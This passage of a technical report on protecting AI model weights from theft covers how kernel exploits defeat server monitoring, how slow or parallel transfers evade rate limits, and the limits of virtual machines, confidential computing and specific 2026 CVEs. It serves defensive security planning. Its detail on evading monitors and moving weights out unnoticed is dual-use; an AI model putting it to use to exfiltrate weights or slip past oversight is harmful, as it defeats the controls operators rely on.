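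An exploit with more steps is not necessarily easier to detect. Quang Le's attack on Google's hardened kernel had four stages, but all the stages of an exploit can run within one process that makes ordinary-looking system calls. Monitoring software that tracks which programs start and which files they open may record very little of this. Failed attempts are easier to notice because they often crash something, but the best exploits rarely fail, and GhostLock needs only about five seconds.

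Once the attacker controls the kernel, monitoring on that server is unreliable because it gets its information from the kernel. If the attacker does so at the third of eight steps, that monitoring has three chances to detect the attack instead of eight. With *q* at 0.2 and independent steps, the attack then goes unnoticed 51% of the time instead of 17%. An alert also has to leave the server before the attacker can suppress it, and someone has to respond to it.

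Extra steps are therefore most useful before the attacker compromises the kernel. After that, the defender depends on equipment the attacker doesn't control, such as a separate log server or a network device. The defender can use it to watch for a large outbound transfer, because the attacker still has to move the weights out of the building.

### The time needed to copy the weights

Sending one terabyte (eight trillion bits) at 100 megabits per second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. If the operator's staff have a 5% chance of noticing the transfer in any given hour, they will miss it 32% of the time. At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes a little over two hours, and they will miss it 89% of the time. These figures assume that each hour is an independent chance to notice the transfer, which overstates the chance of detection if nobody is looking at the right traffic.

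A limit on transfer speed delays an attacker less if they can reduce the amount of data they send or go around the limit. They can store each weight in half as many bits, which halves the transfer time but makes the model somewhat worse. They can also copy different parts from ten servers at once, which is ten times as fast unless the limit applies to everything leaving the data centre. A patient attacker can send a little each day so that the traffic looks normal. To catch this, the operator has to track the total sent over weeks as well as the speed.

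For a server that produces only text, the limit could be very low. A server that generates 10,000 tokens (short pieces of words) per second, at about four bytes each, sends roughly a third of a megabit per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second would leave room for this normal work, but stealing a terabyte would take about 93 days. Servers that produce images or video, and training clusters that regularly save copies of the model elsewhere, need a much higher limit.

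RAND includes limits of this kind, enforced by hardware, in SL4. Its experts argued heatedly about them, with some considering them extremely useful and easy to work under, and others expecting them to fail to stop theft and to badly disrupt legitimate work. Both sides may be right about different systems, since a text server with one narrow connection is far easier to restrict than a research cluster that many people use.

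### Which attackers hardening can stop

People who disagree about the value of hardening often have different attackers in mind. Those who consider it sufficient are usually thinking of amateurs and lone professionals, who look for easy targets and move on when a server is hard to break into. The evidence still supports this view for servers that get fixes within days. Mythos Preview's published Linux exploits would fail on most hardened machines, and exploits for known flaws fail on updated ones. The view is less convincing for servers that get updates a month late, because AI has made kernel exploits affordable for people who could not have written them before. It also fits a leading AI company poorly, because an attacker who wants a particular model's weights has no easier target to move on to, unless another copy is less well protected.

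Others expect an intruder to compromise the kernel eventually, but value hardening because it slows the attack and gives defenders more chances to detect it. The delay helps if the operator can use it, for example with remote logs, a limit on outgoing data and staff who can disconnect a server at night. An operator with none of these gains little if an attack takes six hours instead of one.

A third group argues that nothing inside the kernel can replace a boundary outside it. This position is the most convincing when the attacker is a state with a large budget and a stock of zero-days, because it can pay for another exploit many times over. RAND's requirements for SL4 follow the same reasoning.

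A boundary outside the kernel also depends on assumptions that can be wrong. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a program for running virtual machines that was written in a language meant to prevent memory errors. The flaw let a virtual machine write to host memory it should not have been able to reach. The model could not turn this into a working exploit, but another attacker might. The case for such a boundary is that it can depend on much less code than Linux does, and that an attacker who has taken over the kernel still has to break it.

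## Moving memory protection below the kernel

Because an attacker who controls a kernel can bypass any limit that kernel enforces, some operators move memory protection to a layer the kernel can't change, such as a hypervisor, the processor or the GPU's own hardware. These designs usually involve a host kernel, which runs the physical server, and a guest kernel inside each virtual machine. Whether the weights are safe depends on which kernel the attacker controls.

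### An ordinary virtual machine with its own GPU

A server can assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine. The host gives the guest direct access to the GPU's registers and configures the IOMMU so that the GPU can reach only that guest's memory. NVIDIA's driver then runs in the guest kernel, and the host doesn't need it.

The processor keeps guests apart with a second set of page tables. A guest kernel writes its own tables as usual, but the processor translates the addresses in them again to find the real locations in memory, using tables that only the hypervisor can write. An attacker who controls a guest kernel can map any page that belongs to that virtual machine, but none that belongs to the host or another guest.

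The weights therefore stay safe if an attacker compromises another guest's kernel, but not if the attacker compromises the serving guest's kernel or the host kernel. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) notes that the hypervisor and system administrators can inspect an ordinary guest's memory. According to Gu and colleagues, the host can also read and change the GPU's memory through address windows that the GPU exposes on its link to the CPU.

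On most Linux servers, the hypervisor is KVM, which is part of the host kernel. An attacker who escapes one guest through a flaw such as Januscape may therefore gain control of a kernel that can read the memory of every ordinary guest on the machine.

The operator benefits only if it moves other software out of the serving guest. An attacker who takes over a monitoring agent in a separate guest must escape that guest before reaching the weights.

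### Hiding part of a guest from its own kernel

A hypervisor can also use its page tables to restrict a guest's kernel. Windows has a feature that does this, preventing its kernel from changing approved kernel code or running unapproved code. An attacker who only wants to read memory doesn't need to do either. Quarkslab's exploit, for example, called existing kernel functions and changed kernel data. This protection makes some attacks harder but doesn't keep the weights secret.

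Hiding memory is more useful. The hypervisor removes certain pages from the tables that apply to the guest's main kernel and makes them available only to a small, separate environment in the same virtual machine. Windows can keep login secrets there. A compromised kernel can't map these pages again, unlike pages hidden with Linux's memfd_secret.

Weights in hidden pages would stay secret even if an attacker compromised the guest kernel, but only until the serving program sent them to the GPU. If the guest kernel's driver manages the GPU, an attacker who controls that kernel can read the copy in GPU memory. The hypervisor could instead assign the GPU to the hidden environment, but that environment would then need its own GPU driver and would inherit all of that driver's flaws.

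Memory protection can withstand a compromised host kernel only if the hypervisor is separate from that kernel and also protects the guest from it. KVM in its usual form meets neither condition.

### A confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that create confidential virtual machines. Gu and colleagues explain that each guest has its own temporary encryption key. Hardware in the memory controller encrypts data written to the memory chips and decrypts it when the guest reads it back. The host kernel still schedules the guest and supplies its devices but never has the key.

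NVIDIA's confidential mode extends this protection to the GPU. Loading a model works roughly as follows:

1. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware as it starts.
2. The NVIDIA driver in the guest kernel and the GSP agree on a secret, from which they derive the keys for their communication.
3. The guest obtains a signed attestation report, which identifies the GPU and its firmware, and compares it with values that NVIDIA publishes.
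4. The model owner's key service checks the evidence and releases the key to the weights.
5. The guest decrypts the weights in its protected memory, encrypts them again with a key that it shares with the GPU, and puts them in a staging buffer.
6. The GPU copies the encrypted data from the buffer and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

A compromised host kernel can read the staging buffer but can't decrypt the weights in it. Confidential mode also blocks most of the kernel's direct access to the GPU. Gu and colleagues read every position in the 16 MB window that contains an H100's registers. The share that returned a value other than zero or an error fell from 7.94% with confidential mode off to 0.02% (1,042 positions) with it on. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of the registers do, so outsiders can't easily tell whether those 1,042 are harmless.

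The H100 protects its memory with access controls, not encryption. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the connections between H100s are also unencrypted, and says that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and the connections. Encryption helps against someone who taps the hardware, but not against software the GPU treats as authorised.

The processor decrypts the guest's memory for the guest kernel, which also contains the driver that negotiates the keys and controls the GPU's page tables. An attacker who controls this kernel can therefore read the weights in main memory and in GPU memory without breaking any encryption. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the guest effectively undermines the GPU's protection.

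*RealmEye* (2026) describes how this could happen in Arm's version of confidential virtual machines. An attacker breaks into the guest through its network services or a malicious dependency, then installs a rootkit, software that changes the kernel to hide an intrusion. The rootkit copies out the weights. The operator can't look for the rootkit from the hypervisor, because the hardware stops the hypervisor from reading the guest's memory.

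Attestation doesn't prevent this, since it shows what software the guest started with, not whether someone has exploited it since. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that if a key service still accepts a retired guest image with a known flaw, an attacker can start that image, let it obtain the key and then exploit it. After fixing the driver, the owner must therefore also stop the key service from accepting guests with the old one.

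### One driver exploit in the three designs

The table shows what a driver exploit like Quarkslab's would achieve under each design, assuming the attacker controls an ordinary process that runs in the same guest as the serving program and is allowed to use the GPU.

| | Ordinary virtual machine with a GPU | Hypervisor hides part of the guest | Confidential virtual machine and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
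| What the exploit takes over | The guest kernel | The guest kernel, but not the hidden part | The guest kernel |
| Weights in main memory | Exposed | Safe while they stay in hidden pages | Exposed |
| Weights in GPU memory | Exposed | Exposed if the guest kernel's driver manages the GPU | Exposed |
| Host kernel | Safe unless the attacker has another flaw | Safe unless the attacker has another flaw | Safe unless the attacker has another flaw |
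| Other guests if the host kernel also falls | Exposed | Exposed, unless the hypervisor is separate from the host kernel | Still protected if they are confidential too |
| What the host can inspect | The guest's memory and network traffic | The guest's memory and network traffic | Network traffic only |

The confidential design is no better than an ordinary virtual machine against this attacker. If the attacker's process runs on the host instead, a kernel exploit there exposes the weights in an ordinary guest but not in a confidential one.

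Operators therefore benefit most when they run almost nothing but the serving program in the confidential guest. Log collectors and other users' jobs can run elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image, adding only the libraries the program needs, and keeping the cloud provider's management agents out. An attacker who takes over one of the excluded programs must then get past the processor's protection to reach the guest's memory.

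The host can still limit how fast data leaves the guest. In the confidential design, the attacker therefore needs to compromise the guest to read the weights and may also need to compromise the host to get them out quickly.

### Separating the driver from the weights

AMD's processors can divide a confidential guest into four privilege levels. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that the processor keeps separate read, write and execute permissions for each level on every page. Software at level 0, the most privileged, can grant permissions to the other levels, but no level can grant permissions it doesn't have. A small monitor at level 0 could keep pages that a Linux kernel at a less privileged level can't read, even after an attacker takes over that kernel.

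*The Road to Trust* (2024) uses these levels to build enclaves, which are small protected programs inside a confidential guest. *Cabin* (2024) uses them to confine untrusted programs. Cabin may make it harder for a malicious program to attack the guest kernel, but it relies on that kernel, so it offers no protection once an attacker controls the kernel.

An enclave could protect weights in main memory, but under NVIDIA's current design it could not safely send them to the GPU, because the guest kernel's driver supplies the communication keys, including those the CUDA library uses. Moving the whole driver to level 0 would hide the keys from Linux but give a very large and often flawed piece of software the highest privilege in the guest.

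A better approach would be to move only the code that negotiates keys and controls the GPU's page tables. Metzger and colleagues split an Arm GPU driver in a similar way, though not inside a confidential guest. On an NVIDIA GPU, the change would probably need NVIDIA's help, because the closed firmware is designed to work with a single driver that does both jobs.

Honeycomb, a research design from 2023, runs a monitor inside an AMD confidential guest and checks each GPU program before it executes. It was designed for AMD GPUs, so operators can't simply install it on an NVIDIA server.

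The other possibility is to give the decryption key only to the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a system in which the CPU forwards encrypted weights that it can't decrypt. Compromising the guest kernel would then not expose the weights, provided that the accelerator also blocked the driver from reading its memory. Graviton proposed similar changes to GPU hardware in 2018, but Gu and colleagues note that they could be tested only by emulation. Microsoft's ITX put much of the protection inside a different type of AI processor, Graphcore's IPU.

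*SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 51 ways of protecting GPUs and other accelerators. Of these, 42 rely heavily on protection in the CPU, 43 support only one type of accelerator, and only 12 have public source code. No product appears to keep the weights from the guest's driver on current NVIDIA data-centre GPUs.

*CloakLM* (2026) takes the more modest approach of breaking up the weights and shuffling their physical positions in GPU memory, so that a raw copy is hard to turn back into a model. This could hinder an attacker who can read the memory but doesn't know the layout. An attacker in the guest kernel can look for the layout in the page tables or the serving program, so shuffling makes their work harder but doesn't limit how much they can steal.

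### Two flaws in Linux's support for confidential guests

The lower layers have flaws too. Two of the 481 CVEs in the July 2026 batch are in KVM's code for AMD's encrypted guests. Both endanger the host but don't directly expose the memory of a properly protected guest.

CVE-2026-53360 lets a malicious SEV-SNP guest corrupt the host kernel's memory. A guest can send the host a list of its pages whose state it wants changed. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-53360 Detail*, the host checked that the list stayed below a fixed maximum of 253 entries, but not that it fitted in the buffer the guest had requested. A guest could request a buffer with room for two entries and claim to have supplied ten or more. The host would then read and sometimes write past the end of the buffer.

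The attacker needs control of an SEV-SNP guest on a suitable AMD server processor. The public demonstration loads a module into the guest kernel, so an ordinary process in the guest would first have to gain kernel privileges. Alsawaf dates the flaw to Linux 6.10 and says it could lead to full control of the host. NVD's entry lists memory corruption and leaks of the host's memory layout, but not a complete takeover.

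If an attacker took over the host this way, ordinary guests and any weights on the host would be exposed. Other confidential guests would still have their encryption, which is designed to withstand a hostile host, but the attacker could shut them down or begin attacking the processor's protections.

Bonzini posted the fix on 29 May as the first of 24 patches (*KVM*, 2026). Red Hat's *Bug 2497032 (CVE-2026-53360)* (2026) lists updates dated 8 October, more than four months later. A cloud provider that rents confidential guests to strangers should treat such a flaw as urgent, because any customer who rents one could try to exploit it.

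CVE-2026-63794 is a flaw in a debugging command that lets a host program write to an encrypted guest's memory. NVD's *CVE-2026-63794 Detail* explains that the kernel limited each copy by the space left in the source page but not by the space left in the destination page. According to Alsawaf, the copy could run about 16 bytes into the next page of host kernel memory, which might be enough for an attacker to get root. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-63794* likewise lists a crash or a possible gain in privileges as the impact.

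To use this flaw, an attacker must already control a host process that can open KVM's device file and manage an AMD encrypted guest with debugging enabled. A guest can't trigger it, and guests with debugging disabled stay protected. The host can decrypt a debug-enabled guest's memory even without the flaw, so model owners should never release their keys to a guest with debugging on.

### Attacks on the processor and GPU protections

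Other attacks do cross the boundary between the host and a confidential guest. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used only software to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The processor derives the keys that sign its attestation reports from this secret. An attacker with the secret could forge a report, including one claiming that the server has the latest firmware. A key service that accepted the forged report would send the key to the wrong machine.

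The same paper describes two more attacks on AMD's design. Fabricked changes how the processor routes memory traffic during start-up, which bypasses SEV-SNP's protections. Takekoshi and colleagues used hardware-description tables that the host passes to the guest. Attestation at start-up didn't cover these tables, so a malicious host could put code in them that the guest kernel would run. An attacker who controls the host kernel can therefore take control of the guest kernel, which exposes the weights. The paper suggests using AMD's privilege levels to limit such attacks.

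Intel's design has also had problems. The research that Gu and colleagues cite includes TDXploit (2025), which found new ways to run a TDX guest one instruction at a time and watch its cache use, and TELESCOPE (2026), which leaked data through the processor's performance counters. Methods like these are usually better at recovering small secrets than terabytes of weights, but one such secret could be a decryption key, which an attacker could use to decrypt a stored copy of the weights.

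Attackers with physical access can also use attacks such as BadRAM (2025), which makes two addresses refer to the same memory. NVIDIA's design is not intended to protect against physical attacks.

On the GPU side, Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command between the driver and the GSP and examined the shared buffers that carry them. The message contents were encrypted, but most of the queue's management data was not. A hostile host could see when the driver sent commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. They did not report reading any weights this way. They couldn't determine how well CUDA's own transfers are protected, because the software is closed-source.

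The unencrypted part of each message includes the number of queue slots the message occupies. In GPUBreach, the driver relied on a forged slot count and copied too much data, though the researchers didn't test the attack in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues found that the driver in a confidential guest copies a message into private memory before verifying it. If the driver also relies on the slot count before verifying the message, a hostile host might be able to corrupt the guest kernel. This attack is inferred from the two studies, and neither demonstrated it.

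Phones and other Arm devices can use pKVM, a small hypervisor that protects guests from the main Linux kernel. Vulners' *CVE-2026-0028* describes an arithmetic error in pKVM's memory-sharing code that could cause a write outside the intended area and give a local attacker more privileges. A flaw in pKVM is especially serious because guests rely on it to keep their memory separate.

### How much code each design has to trust

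The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a protection to hold. The figures below measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Component | Approximate size | Interface |
|---|---|---|
| Linux source code | 40 million lines, of which one machine runs a small part | More than 300 system calls, plus each driver's ioctls |
| One Linux GPU driver studied by Metzger and colleagues | More than 3 million lines | Not given |
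| NVIDIA's GSP firmware | Closed; one public release was 62 MB | 1,588 command types in Gu and colleagues' analysis |
| seL4, a small verified kernel | 8,700 lines of C when first verified | About ten system calls |

An ordinary virtual machine depends on the host kernel, the guest kernel and the GPU driver. A confidential virtual machine no longer depends on the host kernel, but it does depend on the processor's security firmware and the GPU's confidential mode. It still contains a Linux kernel and a GPU driver, so its trusted computing base remains very large. A hidden environment or a level 0 monitor can be far smaller if it doesn't have to operate a GPU.

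The interface a driver exposes to attackers matters as much as the driver's size. The operator of a confidential guest can choose to run no untrusted programs in it. Outside attackers can then reach the guest only through the network, the host's virtual devices and the GPU's shared buffers. They can't make system calls to its kernel or send ioctls to its driver, so a large driver is much safer there than on a shared machine.

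### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 shows how much stronger a guarantee can be when the trusted code is small. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that its C code behaves as a precise specification says it should, for every possible input. Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel can't follow a null pointer or write past the end of a buffer. Later proofs showed that, if the system is set up correctly, a program can't use the kernel to read or change memory that it has no right to.

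The original proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work checked the compiled code for some processors. The proofs cover only particular processors and configurations, and don't rule out leaks through timing. They also assume that devices can't overwrite the kernel by DMA, so a system with a GPU depends on a correctly configured IOMMU.

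An operator could, in principle, run Linux and NVIDIA's driver in a virtual machine on top of seL4. On a configuration the proofs cover, this would give strong reason to believe that a compromised guest couldn't read another guest's memory. It wouldn't show that the weights inside the compromised guest were safe.

Nobody has published a comparable proof for a complete GPU stack, partly because the code is so large. The seL4 project took about 20 person-years. At the same effort per line, verifying three million lines would take nearly 7,000. Better automated tools could reduce that a great deal, but researchers would still need an exact description of what the hardware and firmware are supposed to do. Gu and colleagues had to piece together the roles of NVIDIA's security processors from patents, talks and intercepted messages. The driver also changes every few months, and it runs alongside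 several other processors that share its memory.

Proving a much smaller component correct may be feasible. If a few thousand lines of code controlled the GPU's page tables and keys, researchers could try to prove that this code never gave one program access to another's memory. They would still have to assume that the GPU followed the page tables.

### What NVIDIA, Anthropic and RAND claim

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says confidential computing protects against a host administrator reading a guest's memory and an attacker taking unencrypted weights from disk. It explicitly excludes vulnerable serving code inside the guest, malicious guest images, side channels and a compromised administrator of the key service. The host's operator can still turn the machine off.

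Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the protected environment. They say that the environment's memory is inaccessible "even to the operating system kernel". This is true of the host kernel, but a protected virtual machine also has its own kernel, and they list flaws in that kernel and in the accelerator's driver among the risks.

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* similarly says that the protection holds even if the "underlying operating system" is compromised. This doesn't include the guest's operating system, though a reader could easily think it does.

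Confidential computing first appears in RAND's security levels at SL4, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state-backed groups, with the qualification "when available". According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attacks, keys that the protected environment generates and stores itself, and signed code audited to ensure it doesn't leak the weights. Turning on confidential mode is therefore not enough to reach SL4, and a guest with an ordinary Linux kernel and NVIDIA's driver will struggle to meet the audit requirement because nobody can audit millions of lines of code to that standard.

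### Use in 2026 and the cost

Operators can already buy these protections. *Confidential LLM Inference* reported in September 2025 that Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud offered H100s in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) describes Google's version, which combines an H100 with an Intel confidential virtual machine. The company Manifold uses confidential virtual machines to run customers' models on machines whose owners it doesn't trust. It is unclear whether the leading AI companies serve their largest models this way.

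Confidential computing can now run with very little loss of speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same server with confidential mode on and off. The server had eight B200 GPUs and used Intel's TDX.

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU with patched, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
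| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Serving with standard software and unsuitable settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from sending work to the GPU in small pieces. Each submission took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a test with about 181 submissions per step of text generation, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the researchers recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one piece, it took only 4% longer.

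Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data. The slowdown of 10–13% is more than 30 times the 0.3% of running time that weekly half-hour restarts would take, so a company might reasonably adopt confidential mode for serving long before training. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure start-up, attestation or traffic between servers, which could matter for the largest models.

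Encryption on the CPU, which uses only about one core per GPU, limits how fast weights load. At the measured 10 GB per second, a 125 GB share of a model would take about 12.5 seconds to copy to its GPU. Confidential mode also takes up about 700 MB of each GPU's 183 GB of memory.

Confidential mode makes debugging harder, though the effect is difficult to quantify. NVIDIA's profiling tool stops recording what happens on the GPU, and the usual GPU timers become so unreliable that they can report negative times. NVIDIA imposes these limits deliberately, because detailed measurements could leak protected data. Engineers can do much of their tuning on an identical server with confidential mode off, using a model that isn't secret, but they have fewer tools for tracking down a fault that appears only in confidential mode.
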